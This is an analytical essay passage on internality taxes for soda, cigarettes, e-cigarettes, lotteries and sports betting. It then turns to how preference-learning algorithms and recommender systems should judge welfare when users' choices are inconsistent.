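The two halves of the benchmark also need different justifications. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2023), in *Sin Taxes*, list biased beliefs and limited attention as sources of internalities alongside lapses of self-control. If a buyer thinks an ounce of soda does 4 cents of harm when it really does 5, she is wrong about what she is buying, and her choice meets Bernheim's test of characterization failure. With a β of 0.7, she takes 2.8 cents of harm into account. If she knew the facts, she would take 3.5 cents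 into account, so her own preferences at the moment of purchase justify a tax of 0.7 cents. The long-run criterion, which counts the full 5 cents, raises the tax to 2.2 cents. An economist who rejects that criterion can accept the first 0.7 cents and reject the rest, although a clear label might correct the false belief with less burden on people who already know the facts.

The rest depends on the word "should" in the survey. A panel member fills in the form at home, probably without a drink in her hand. Like Joe at the cafeteria counter, she might answer differently in front of one. Treating her answer as a measure of error favors the self who judges at a distance, just as setting β to 1 does. But the survey does separate people who complain about their drinking from those who drink just as much and don't mind, while a tax based only on an average β would treat them alike.

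### Whether the tax reaches the right people

Even if the estimate of the average internality is correct, the best tax depends on who cuts back. Schmacker and Smed (2023), in *Sin Taxes and Self-Control*, tested this in Denmark, where the government raised its tax on sugary soft drinks in January 2012, roughly halved it in July 2013 and abolished it in January 2014. Shop prices for these drinks rose by 12.5% after the increase and fell by 23.4% with the repeal.

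Schmacker and Smed followed the purchases of 1,278 households that had also completed a standard 36-item questionnaire on self-control. People with low scores weighed more for their height, and reported wanting to lose weight and eat better. When the soft drink tax went up, people with low scores cut their purchases significantly less than people with high scores. When it came down, both groups increased their purchases to a similar extent. Butter purchases followed the same pattern. Differences in income, education, nutrition knowledge, taste for unhealthy food or distance from the German border didn't explain why the groups responded differently.

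Schmacker and Smed suggest that habit explains why drinkers with more self-control responded differently to the soft drink tax. A tax that is expected to last makes a habit more expensive for years, and people who discount the future heavily care less about that. More of the self-controlled drinkers therefore gave up soft drinks when the tax rose. By the time it fell, they had lost the habit, so fewer of them came back.

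In a 2019 draft, Schmacker and Smed concluded that taxes are not an effective tool for targeting self-control problems. Their result counts against the assumption that the most biased buyers respond most, but it supports a lower tax rather than none. If Anna responds half as much as Ben, the best rate falls from 0.75 to 0.5 cents. The higher soft drink tax lasted only 18 months, and habits may take longer to change. Research that Schmacker and Smed cite on Mexico's tax found that buyers responded more in the long run than in the short run.

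Both Homescan and the Danish panel miss drinks that people buy and finish away from home. Dubois, Griffith and O'Connell (2020) studied those purchases in *How Well Targeted Are Soda Taxes?*, estimating each person's preferences from repeated observations. They found that a soda tax is relatively effective at reducing the sugar intake of the young, but less effective for people whose overall diet is high in sugar. They also found that the tax is unlikely to be strongly regressive, especially if people benefit from avoiding harm they would otherwise have done to themselves.

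Their findings and the Danish ones are compatible because they group people differently. Young people may neglect distant harm more than most, and heavy sugar eaters have more harm to neglect, but neither age nor diet shows that a person is making a mistake. A self-control questionnaire comes closer to measuring what the formula requires, though a general tendency to give in to temptation is not a measure of β either. Nobody has yet measured both the internality from soda and the response to a soda tax in the same people well enough to determine the weights.

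### What the tax should fall on

People generally buy fewer soft drinks when a government taxes them, according to research that Schmacker and Smed review. Buying fewer does not necessarily reduce harm, though. Many consumers avoided Philadelphia's tax by shopping outside the city, and a study of Mexico found that calories from untaxed sugary products offset the reduction from soft drinks. If switching to sweets brings back half of the neglected harm that drinking less soda removes, an internality of 1.5 cents an ounce justifies a tax of only about 0.75 cents an ounce.

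The harm comes from the sugar, which is an argument for taxing drinks by sugar content rather than volume. Britain's levy does this in bands, so manufacturers can pay less by using less sugar. When official forecasts of its revenue halved in 2018, George Osborne, the former finance minister who had introduced it, called this a sign of success. In November 2025 the British government announced that from January 2028 the levy will start at 4.5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres instead of 5, and will cover sweetened milk drinks that had been exempt.

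Mexico has moved further from the internality argument. In January 2026 it nearly doubled its tax on sugary drinks, to about 3.1 pesos a litre, and introduced a tax of 1.5 pesos a litre on drinks with calorie-free sweeteners. A government might tax diet drinks to raise money or because it suspects that sweeteners are harmful, but harm from sugar that consumers neglect can't justify the tax, which makes switching to diet drinks less attractive. Denmark left its tax on diet drinks unchanged when it raised its tax on sugary drinks in 2012.

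### Letting buyers choose their own tax

O'Donoghue and Rabin propose a way to sort buyers without measuring anyone's self-control. The government would set a high tax but let people buy a cheap licence in advance to avoid it. People who think the pleasure is worth the harm would buy one, while those who would rather not drink soda next month would go without, and the tax would deter them when the craving came. If people knew their future tastes exactly, a 1-cent licence would lead them to consume almost exactly what they had planned. Even a naive person would choose correctly, since she would see no reason to pay for an exemption on drinks she doesn't intend to buy.

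In practice, people lose licences or arrive at the shop without having thought about one, and the high tax then stops some of them from buying drinks they would be right to enjoy. O'Donoghue and Rabin also warn that people project their current tastes onto the future. A thirsty customer might buy a year's exemption she would not otherwise want, just as hunger influenced the snack plans in Amsterdam.

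With licences, the government would not need to estimate β, but it would still have to choose which self's preferences count. A person who buys a licence is still choosing in advance, and someone who later buys a drink without a licence pays a tax that only her earlier self wanted.

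## Internality estimates for tobacco and gambling

Cigarettes do much more harm than soft drinks, so even a weak present bias can justify a large tax on them. But economists long used Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's 1988 theory of rational addiction, in which a smoker knows that every cigarette damages her health and strengthens her later cravings. She smokes only if the pleasure is worth this to her, so only the harm she does to others justifies a tax.

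In 2001 Jonathan Gruber and Botond Köszegi kept most of this model but gave the smoker a β below 1. She still looks ahead. If the government announces a future tax increase, she starts cutting down at once, because a weaker habit will be easier to give up when the price rises. Gruber and Köszegi found this pattern in American data, but both models predict it, so it can't show whether smokers are present-biased.

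Smokers' failed plans are more suggestive. Among American high school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31% had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who had expected to quit were still smoking, compared with 72% of those who had expected to continue. Naive present bias would explain this, but so would simply underestimating how hard it is to quit.

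### The cost of a pack

Gruber and Köszegi counted only the harm from early death. They valued a worker's life at $6.4 million, which made an extra year at the end of a smoker's life worth $99,110. Smokers die 6.1 years early on average, so the loss came to $30.45 per pack. This was roughly a hundred times the usual estimates of the harm smokers do to other people.

With a β of 0.9 and a δ of 1, a smoker neglects a tenth of that harm, or about $3.05 a pack. The best tax is lower because a sophisticated smoker already holds back a little to make it easier for her later selves to abstain. Gruber and Köszegi's estimates of the best tax ranged from $0.33 to $2.89 a pack, depending on how strongly past smoking drives current smoking and how fast that effect fades. They ruled out the lowest figures because smoking had quickly settled at a new level after earlier tax changes, and concluded that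 the tax for self-harm should be at least about $1 a pack. The average American cigarette tax at the time, federal and state combined, was 65 cents. Gruber and Köszegi expected the best tax for naive smokers to be higher, but did not calculate it.

The result is sensitive to β. The tax is $1.70 in one of their middle cases, but the same formula gives $4.60 if β is 0.75. Gruber has written that his work with Köszegi suggests a tax of $5 to $10 a pack.

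### Rasmusen's objection

These figures use the long-run criterion. Gruber and Köszegi defend it by pointing out that a smoker voting today on a tax that starts tomorrow would judge it by her long-run preferences. In *Smoking's 'Internalities'*, Gruber also bases the case for higher taxes on smokers' "future preferences".

Rasmusen objects to letting the earliest self decide for the others. Judged by that self's preferences, a man might be better off committing to climb Mount Everest without oxygen next year just so he can boast about it at a party tonight. This objection applies to a first self who is biased towards tonight. It is weaker against Gruber and Köszegi, who set β to 1, so that the party counts no more than a few hours on the mountain. They mention using the first self's own preferences only as an alternative, which would lower the tax slightly.

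Economists often approve of a policy if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if nobody pays. Rasmusen's proposed replacement applies this test to a person's earlier and later selves, as if they were different people. The smoker with a δ of 0.5 and no present bias gains 1 unit of pleasure now and loses 1.9 later, which makes her better off under the long-run criterion. But if the interest rate is 5%, her later self could give up 1.05 units of consumption to provide her earlier self with 1, and would gladly do so to avoid losing 1.9. A ban therefore passes Rasmusen's test.

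This answers the complaint that the long-run criterion ignores the self who falls ill, but it makes the case against smoking depend on the smoker's access to credit, which seems hard to justify. If she has already borrowed heavily against her future income, her later self has nothing to offer, and Rasmusen shows that only present bias can then justify a ban. The earlier self also receives none of the imagined compensation. Rasmusen mentions a proposal by Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla that would provide some. Smokers could buy a licence that exposes them to high cigarette taxes later but also entitles them to a lump sum.

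Gruber and Köszegi's case for some tax doesn't depend on this dispute. They show that every self gains from a very small tax. As with soda, the tax does each self almost no harm, and it makes her later selves smoke less, which she wants. The choice of standard therefore matters mainly for how high the tax should be.

### Subtracting the pleasure of smoking

American regulators face a similar problem when they assess rules such as warning labels. If a rule leads people to smoke less, their health improves but they lose some of the pleasure of smoking. *Tobacco Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* examines how to value this "foregone consumer surplus", meaning what the cigarettes were worth to smokers beyond the price they paid. Economists can express the loss as an offset, which is the percentage to subtract from the health gain.

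The size of the offset follows from an assumption about what the smoker really wants. Suppose a pack does $30 of harm and she was only just willing to buy it. Leaving aside its effect on her habit, the pleasure must have been worth the price plus whatever part of the harm she took into account.

| Assumption about the smoker | Pleasure lost, net of the price | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| She knows the harm and accepts it | $30 | 100% |
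| Her plans are right, and β is 0.9 | $27 | 90% |
| Her plans are right, and β is 0.75 | $22.50 | 75% |
| She has no present bias but thinks the harm is half what it is | $15 | 50% |
| She gets nothing from smoking that she values | $0 | 0% |

If a rule produces $100 million of health gains from such packs, the net benefit is between zero and $100 million. The offset is larger for packs that the smoker valued more, so a ban would have a larger offset than a small price rise.

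The last row would suit someone whose craving is only a malfunction, as in Bernheim and Rangel's account of drug cues, but it suits other smokers less well. Gruber and Köszegi cite a finding that eight in ten American smokers express a desire to quit, but someone can want to quit eventually and still enjoy today's cigarette. The fourth row doesn't require an economist to overrule any of the smoker's aims, because she would give up the pack herself if she knew the facts.

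### When a subsidy may be better than a tax

Researchers dispute how harmful e-cigarettes are and how much smoking they replace. For *Optimal Regulation of E-cigarettes*, Allcott and Rafkin (2022) surveyed public health experts, who reported that vaping was more harmful than earlier research had suggested. Allcott and Rafkin also estimated that e-cigarettes replaced relatively few cigarettes. In their simulations, the optimal tax was on average higher than the taxes governments had recently charged. But they found that a subsidy could be better if vaping is safer than the experts reported and replaces more smoking, or if consumers overestimate its harm.

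If a user overestimates the harm from vaping, the right policy can change from a tax to a subsidy. Suppose a vaping session does 5 cents of harm, like the ounce of soda, and the user's β is again 0.7. If she knows the harm, she takes only 3.5 cents of it into account, so the right tax is 1.5 cents. If she thinks the harm is 8 cents, she takes 5.6 cents into account, so the government should subsidize each session by 0.6 cents. Her two errors nearly cancel out, so correcting only her belief would leave her vaping too much by the long-run criterion.

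Substitution can also turn the best tax on vaping into a subsidy. Suppose she knows the harm from vaping but still neglects 1.5 cents of it per session. She also neglects 20 cents of harm from each cigarette, and the cigarette tax does nothing to correct this. If every ten vaping sessions replace one cigarette, each session prevents 2 cents of neglected harm, so a subsidy of half a cent per session is best.

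A government that only wanted revenue would have a different reason to tax cigarettes and e-cigarettes at different rates. Slides from the International Health Economics Association (IHEA, 2025) estimate that a 1% price rise reduces demand by 0.4% for cigarettes and by between 1% and 2.3% for e-cigarettes. Under the simplest rule for raising revenue, the tax rate on cigarettes should be between 2.5 and about 6 times the rate on e-cigarettes. That rule assumes that people's purchases reflect their interests, whereas the internality argument depends on what people misunderstand or neglect.

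### Lottery tickets

A lottery player may misjudge the odds or give them the wrong weight. In *What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries?*, Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues (2025) studied American lotteries using sales data and a new nationally representative survey. Sales responded more to the expected value of the jackpot than to the ticket price, and didn't respond to changes in the second prize. Someone interested only in average winnings would value an extra cent of expected winnings equally, whichever prize it came from. The sales pattern fits a theory in which people give very small probabilities too much weight, although the standard versions of that theory don't fit the data.

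The survey also measured numeracy, statistical reasoning and other signs of bias. People with worse scores spent more on lotteries, and in a 2021 version of the study, Lockwood and colleagues found that these measures statistically accounted for 43% of purchases. People who are bad at arithmetic may also enjoy lotteries more for other reasons, so this figure does not directly measure how much less people would buy if they reasoned better. In Lockwood and colleagues' model, current multi-state lotteries raise welfare overall but may harm heavy spenders.

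Whether a lottery player's overweighting of a tiny chance is a mistake depends on why she does it. If she thinks her chance is one in a million when it is one in 300 million, she is wrong about what she is buying. If she knows the odds and still finds the jackpot irresistible, she is more like the people in the Allais paradox, who have no false beliefs about the probabilities. She may simply enjoy imagining for a few days what she would do with the money.

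### An experiment with sports bettors

Sports bettors make a simpler error about money. In 2018 the Supreme Court allowed states to legalise sports betting, and Americans wagered $121 billion on it in 2023. Brown, Grasley and Guido (2025), in *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?*, followed 444 frequent bettors for two months in 2024. The bettors linked their betting accounts to the study, so the researchers could compare the bettors' predictions with what happened.

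On average, the bettors expected to break even but lost 7.5 cents of every dollar they wagered. They remembered their past returns as slightly worse than they were, so forgotten losses do not explain the error. They may have attributed their losses to bad luck and their wins to skill. The error was largest among people who mostly bet on parlays, which pay out only if several predictions all come true.

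The researchers measured self-control with the same method as the gym experiment, offering a bonus of 2 cents for each dollar that a person cut from their betting. The bonus would have been worth $15.72 on average to people with no wish to restrain themselves, but participants valued it at $17.58. They expected it to reduce their betting by $274 over the month, so the extra $1.86 comes to about 0.7 cents per dollar of reduced betting. Participants did not underestimate how much they would bet, so the researchers found no sign of naivety.

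Brown and colleagues estimate that the best single tax is 4.97 cents per dollar wagered, compared with about 2 cents in 2023. This is less than the sum of the two average biases because the heaviest bettors, who count for more in setting the tax, are less overoptimistic. The tax would cut betting by about 30% but achieve only half the gain of a tax tailored to each person. Some bettors have little or no bias, and 9% were too pessimistic about their returns.

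Two gentler remedies had little effect. The researchers showed half of the participants their past returns, but this did not make them less optimistic on average, since most had not overestimated those returns. They also asked half of the participants to set a weekly betting limit of any size. These limits would have reduced betting by only 3%, whereas the model implied that removing participants' self-control problems would reduce it by 7.7%. Many were unsure how much they would want to bet in later weeks, so avoiding a strict limit may have been reasonable.

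The sample was almost entirely male and mostly well educated, and showed fewer signs of problem gambling than frequent sports bettors in a national survey. Brown and colleagues therefore think their estimates of bias may be too low for frequent bettors in general. The study was too small to measure the harm to people with severe gambling problems.

### Beliefs and impatience

These studies compare people's actual choices with different undistorted ones.

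| Study | The undistorted choice | Whether it favours one self |
|---|---|---|
| Gruber and Köszegi, cigarettes | What the smoker would plan in advance | Yes |
| Allcott and Rafkin, beliefs about e-cigarettes | What she would buy if she knew the health harm | No, but experts must agree on the harm |
| Lockwood and colleagues, lotteries | What she would buy without the measured biases | Only if some of these are differences in taste |
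| Brown and colleagues, overoptimism | What the bettor would wager if he knew his average loss | No |
| Brown and colleagues, self-control | What he would wager if he chose in advance | Yes |

A bettor who expects to break even keeps betting until another dollar adds nothing to his enjoyment. If he knew that he loses an average of 7.5 cents on each dollar, he would stop once another dollar added only 7.5 cents' worth of enjoyment. His Monday self and his self just before Saturday's match may disagree about how much to bet, but both believe he will break even, and each would bet less without that false belief.

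Gruber and Köszegi's smoker has no false belief, so if an economist judges by her preferences at the moment of choice, her tax falls to zero, as the soda buyer's does. Most of the betting tax would remain, because only about 0.7 cents of the average bias comes from self-control problems. Someone who rejected the long-run criterion would still support a tax of roughly 4 cents, about twice the 2023 average.

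Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the long-run criterion is "sometimes disputed", whereas they call misperceptions of financial returns "objective mistakes". They defend the criterion with evidence that problem gamblers can't properly weigh the consequences of betting when they feel a compulsion to gamble. This evidence supports using the criterion for people with a compulsion, but only 2% of their participants said they couldn't stop themselves from betting.

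Correcting a belief still involves some judgement about welfare. A bettor may enjoy a match more because he thinks he is going to win, and Brown and colleagues count that enjoyment as a real benefit. If telling him the truth spoiled his fun, he might be worse off. But judging this would require knowing how much he values the illusion, not deciding which of his selves should define his welfare.

### Whether bettors notice the tax

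In 2025, state taxes on betting companies ranged from 6.75% of revenue in Iowa to 51% in New York. The companies keep about 9 cents of each dollar wagered, so these rates come to roughly 0.6 and 4.6 cents per dollar wagered. New York's tax is already close to the one Brown and colleagues recommend. Ohio and Illinois doubled their taxes in 2024, and a July 2025 federal law limits how much of their losses gamblers can deduct from taxable income.

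These taxes correct a bettor's choices only if they change the price he thinks he is paying. Betting companies have usually offered the same odds in every state, so a tax in one state may barely change the odds. DraftKings, one of the largest, planned to charge customers a fee to cover New York's tax but dropped the plan after they complained. Even if the odds get worse, a bettor who overlooks a loss of 7.5 cents on the dollar may not notice when it rises to 10. Brown and colleagues assume that bettors fully notice the tax.

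Bettors can also respond to a tax by moving to markets it doesn't cover. *Sensible sports betting* (2026), from the American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM), warns that sports betting is now available through federally regulated prediction markets, which contribute nothing to state tax revenue and have fewer consumer protections. Stanford IFDM's *The Rise of Sports Betting* (2026) suggests that the biases found in sports bettors can help explain the risks to consumers in those markets. In the 2024 experiment, people who cut back reported moving only about 4% of the reduction to illegal betting, but this result covered a single month and did not test a move to prediction markets. If half of the betting that a tax discouraged moved to an untaxed market with the same losses and biases, the best tax would fall to about 2.5 cents per dollar.

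## Systems that learn values from inconsistent choices

A tax has one rate for everybody, so it fits few people exactly. A shopping service, news feed or AI assistant can instead learn from each user's choices and tailor what it offers her. Like economists, its designers then have to decide what is good for her when her choices conflict.

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg et al. (2023) imagine a "smart" pantry that learns its owner's preferences from what she eats and stocks her kitchen to match. The employees in the Amsterdam snack experiment chose unhealthy snacks more often on the day than a week ahead. A pantry that learned from what they ate on the day would fill up with chocolate and crisps, while one that learned from their choices a week ahead would hold much more fruit. Both could be very good at predicting the choices they recorded. Kleinberg et al. warn that machine learning's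 focus on predicting behaviour can hide its failures.

### Revealed preference by machine

In reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a system a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and the system learns behavior that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers what an agent values from how it behaves. When the agent is a person, the method is an automated form of revealed preference, with reward in place of utility.

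A system that infers a person's values from her choices needs a behavioural model, which is a rule linking what she values to what she does. The simplest rule is that she always picks the option she values most. A more common one, noisy rationality, is that she usually picks the better option but sometimes slips, especially when the options are close in value. In the usual version, she picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(αV), where V is its value to her and α measures how reliably she chooses. If α is 1 and she picks chocolate twice as often as fruit, the system infers that chocolate is worth about 0.7 units more to her, because e^0.7 is about 2.

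A model that assumes noisy rationality treats inconsistent choices as random slips, so it can't explain predictable reversals. Suppose the present-biased person plans in period 1 to take B, then takes A in period 2. A system using this model will infer from one choice of each kind that she is indifferent. If most of its data come from period 2, it will infer that A is better and treat her plans as slips. Online platforms mostly record what people do in the moment, so the model tends to favour the later self because most of the data are her choices.

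### Two accounts of the same choices

A system could instead treat the reversal as a systematic error, but it would have to decide in which of the two periods she made it. Two of Bernheim's readings of the β and δ model give different answers. On the temptation account, B is better and taking A is the mistake. On the distance account, her true discount factor is 0.6 per period, so A is better and her plan to take B was the mistake.

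Both accounts predict the same choices, so observing more choices can't change the probabilities a system assigns to the accounts. If its designers set the initial probability of the temptation account at 90%, it will still be 90% after a million choices.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits a person's behaviour into a reward function, which captures what she values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and includes all her biases. The paper proves that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because the planner could ignore the reward function and always produce the behaviour observed.

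The table shows five ways to split the choices between A and B. The last three are examples of what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate accounts.

| Account | What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Temptation | B more than A | Plans well, then gives in |
| Distance | A more than B | Plans badly, then corrects herself |
| No errors | Choosing B in period 1 and A in period 2 | Always does what she values |
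| Only errors | Choosing A in period 1 and B in period 2 | Always does the opposite of what she values |
| No values | Nothing | Follows a fixed routine |

Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, without assumptions about the planner, a system that pursues a reward function compatible with someone's behaviour might do at least half as badly by her true values as the worst possible system.

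### Why the simplest account isn't the right one

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea by measuring an account's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They find that the degenerate accounts are among the simplest.

Any full account of a person's values and biases contains enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so the shortest program that describes only her behaviour is at most slightly longer than the shortest full account. Adding that she values exactly what she does takes very little extra code. We also can't use simplicity to distinguish someone who pursues her values fairly well from someone who has the opposite values and pursues them equally badly, because a programmer can turn one account into the other by adding two minus signs.

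Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the accounts people find reasonable are more complex. Such an account has to include how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, seeing an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for something, and the account would have to explain why this seems to affect chocolate more than wine. People's views about rationality also vary. When researchers asked about the Allais paradox, people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

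The measure of simplicity depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the reasonable account is the shortest, but they would first need to know which account is reasonable.

The degenerate accounts are easy to dismiss as descriptions of real people. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about each other's values and mistakes, and conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which observation alone can't supply. A system could use the same assumptions and, for instance, side with the dental patient who asks for an anaesthetic, as most people would. But people agree much less about the temptation and distance accounts, so shared assumptions are least helpful for choices like the one between A and B.

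### Learning preferences and biases together

One approach is to build a particular bias into the behavioural model and have the system estimate its strength. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for agents who walk through a grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. The shortest route to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop. A naive agent who prefers the café takes that route but gives in when she gets near the doughnuts, while a sophisticated agent takes a longer route to avoid them.

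Their program considers many possible agents, which differ in how much they value each restaurant, how strongly they discount the future, whether they foresee their own reversals, which places they believe are open and how noisily they choose. It calculates how probable each agent is, given the observed route. In one test, an agent went to a doughnut shop on two trips and took the long route to the café on a third. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café. A model without present bias inferred that she preferred doughnuts and could account for the detour only as noise.

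The detour is informative because someone who simply wanted doughnuts would have no reason to avoid the shop. But she may instead have been heading for a noodle shop on the longer route, not knowing it was closed. When Evans and his co-authors asked people to explain such routes in their own words, false beliefs and ordinary preferences were more common explanations than temptation.

The program's conclusion that she prefers the café also depends on a welfare criterion. Evans and colleagues define her preferences by her utilities before discounting, which in effect adopts the long-run criterion. They compare the program's inferences with human judgments. Of 50 people shown the same three trips, 54% thought she preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so opinion may have been evenly split. Even close agreement would show only that the program infers preferences as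 people do. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority for future work.

### What remains hidden when the bias is known

Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that a system generally can't work out what would be best for a person under a different pattern of discounting, even if it knows exactly how she discounts the future and whether she is naive about how her preferences will change.

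They illustrate the types of behaviour with a gym. The payoffs are −1 for buying a membership, −16 for exercising in the next period, and 30 for the benefit one period later. The person divides a payoff t periods away by 1 + t. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 to her, so she wants to carry it out. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. A naive person buys the membership and never uses it, and a sophisticated one doesn't buy it. Skalse and Abate add a "resolute" person, who buys it and exercises because she keeps to her original preferences.

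A person who never joins the gym might therefore value exercise highly and distrust herself, or she might have no interest in it. Knowing her type and how she discounts the future rules out some explanations, but not enough to determine what she values.

The choice between A and B in period 2 shows why. Suppose a system has the correct value of β, 0.6, and enough data from her noisy choices to infer that A is worth 1 unit more to her than waiting. Since A is worth 10, waiting must be worth 9. She might get nothing at first and 15 units in period 3, since 0.6 × 15 = 9. Or she might gain 12 units at once from anticipation, then lose 5 units in period 3 when B disappoints her, since 12 − 0.6 × 5 = 9. With β set to 1, waiting is worth 15 in the first case and 7 in the second, so by the long-run criterion it is better than A in the first case and worse in the second.

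Her choice in period 1 would help the system if it could assume that locking in B gives her the same experiences as waiting for it freely. She would then lock in B if it gave her 15 units, but A if B would disappoint her. Skalse and Abate's model doesn't include this assumption, because it lets rewards differ between situations. Someone who dislikes resisting temptation, for example, might enjoy the wait more if she has no choice.

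Skalse and Abate prove that if two patterns of discounting give the next period different weights, then in nearly every environment of limited length, another reward function fits the same observed behaviour but implies a different best course of action. The long-run criterion always changes that weight for someone with present bias. However, the proof doesn't show that the alternative reward function is plausible. Economists estimating β usually assume that a good gives the same utility whenever a person consumes it, which can exclude many strange alternatives. But such assumptions can't distinguish the temptation account from the distance account, because both assign the same payoffs to A and B.

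More recent work has moved away from inferring values from choices alone. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that choices reflect impulses, social pressure and addiction as well as values, and that separating these requires judgements that can't be drawn from the choices themselves. They propose "thick models of value", which would also represent why people want things. An assistant asked for health advice might then learn that the user wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life.

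Knowing a person's reasons could show that she is mistaken about the facts, or that she disapproves of a choice even as she makes it. It helps less if her reasons change with the setting, as Joe's did between the cake counter and the mirror. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

### What longer sessions say about users

Recommender systems, which select what people see on social media and video sites, already learn from inconsistent choices on a huge scale. Many optimise engagement, meaning clicks, shares, viewing time and similar behaviour. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, ask what would happen if a platform cared only about its users' welfare but judged that welfare by engagement.

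Their user has two sets of preferences. One is impulsive and responds only to the item in front of her. The other looks ahead and decides whether to open the platform at all. After each item there is a probability p that impulse carries her on to the next, whether or not she wants to continue. There is also a probability q that further items still have something to offer her. While they do, an item is worth v on average, and it takes time she could have spent on something worth W elsewhere. If she visits, the expected value of the session to her forward-looking side is

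(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term is what she gains from the items she wants, and the second is what she loses by staying too long. The expected length of the session is 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) items. The table shows the results when v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9.

| Chance that impulse carries her on | Items she wants | Extra items | Session length | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
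| 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 80% | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 83.3% | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 85% | None | None | 0 | 0 |

As the platform makes its content harder to stop watching, sessions get longer and she gets less out of them. Just after engagement peaks, she quits altogether, because she foresees that a visit will do her more harm than good. But longer sessions can also be better for her. If q rises to about 0.93 and impulse plays no part, she again watches 14 items on average, and the session is worth 7 to her instead of 1. The platform can't distinguish these cases by session length.

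Content that is hard to stop watching isn't always bad for her either. Suppose the average value of an item rises with p, from 1.5 when p is 0 to 1.9 when p is 1. When p is 0.5, the session is worth 6, compared with 5 when impulse plays no part. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this content to a tasty salad, and the harmful kind to crisps that a well-meaning host keeps refilling because the guests keep eating them.

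These conclusions depend on which self's preferences count. Kleinberg and colleagues openly take the forward-looking preferences as the person's "actual" ones, so the extra items count only as lost time. If the pleasure of watching them also counted, and was worth more than 1 unit an item, the 14-item session might be better for her than the 10-item one.

*Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) proposes that designers could move algorithms from people's "wants" towards their "shoulds" by observing behaviour over a longer time. If a user stays away from the platform for months, that is evidence that her long sessions weren't doing her much good. This is only a partial remedy, because someone who repeatedly plans to take B and then takes A will produce both kinds of choice for as long as a system observes her. Giving her decision to stay away more weight than her decision to keep watching still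 favours the self who plans.

### Recommending what people would ideally read

A platform can also ask people what they want. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) trained one algorithm on what people actually wanted to read and another on what they would ideally want to read. They showed 898 people posts about 52 news articles and asked them to rate each article in both ways. The algorithms learned to predict a person's ratings of ten articles from whether she was inclined to read each of the other 42 now or save it for later.

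The main experiment had 6,488 new participants. Each was recommended one article, which was chosen to suit their actual preferences, chosen to suit their ideal preferences, or picked at random. The two preference-based algorithms made the same recommendation for many people, so the researchers focused on the 2,504 for whom the recommendations differed. Everyone eventually read the recommended article, including those who had chosen not to. The results below are average scores on a seven-point scale, except for the share of people who chose to read the article.

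| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People were also willing to pay about a fifth more for a service that recommended what they would ideally read. This weakens the argument that a company has to maximise clicks to succeed, although the payments were hypothetical and each person had seen only one recommendation.

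Khambatta and colleagues claim in their title that ideal recommendations make users better off, but their results reproduce the conflict between actual and ideal preferences. People got more enjoyment from the articles that suited their actual preferences, but looking back, they thought more highly of the ones that suited their ideals. An economist who thinks people judge a pleasure best while they are having it could cite the same results against the claim. People's willingness to use the service again is better evidence for it, since they reported this after reading the article, but the difference was less than a fifth of a point.

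### Evidence from social media feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected with the most recent posts from the accounts each user followed. Pandey and Milli describe the study as a preregistered randomised experiment. The algorithm showed people more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm picked.

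Someone can reply angrily to a post and say almost immediately that she doesn't want posts like it. Unlike in the conflict between A and B, her judgement and behaviour conflict at nearly the same moment, so an economist who sides with her judgement isn't simply favouring a self who is far from the temptation. This makes the case for overruling her behaviour stronger than it is for a broken plan, at least if she would say the same while typing the reply.

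Milli and colleagues also explored a feed that ranks posts by what users say they want. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but it may reinforce echo chambers, in which people mostly see views they already hold. Seeing opposing views may benefit society even if each user would rather avoid them, so, as with externalities, satisfying every user's own preferences wouldn't settle what the feed should show.

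The designer of a system that relies on behaviour still has to decide which behaviour counts. In 2026, researchers reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that X (formerly Twitter) prioritises engagement above all else in its "For You" feed. One of them, Ziv Epstein, attributed the amount of ragebait partly to differences between types of engagement, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). A designer who counts likes but not angry replies is deciding which choices belong in the welfare-relevant domain.

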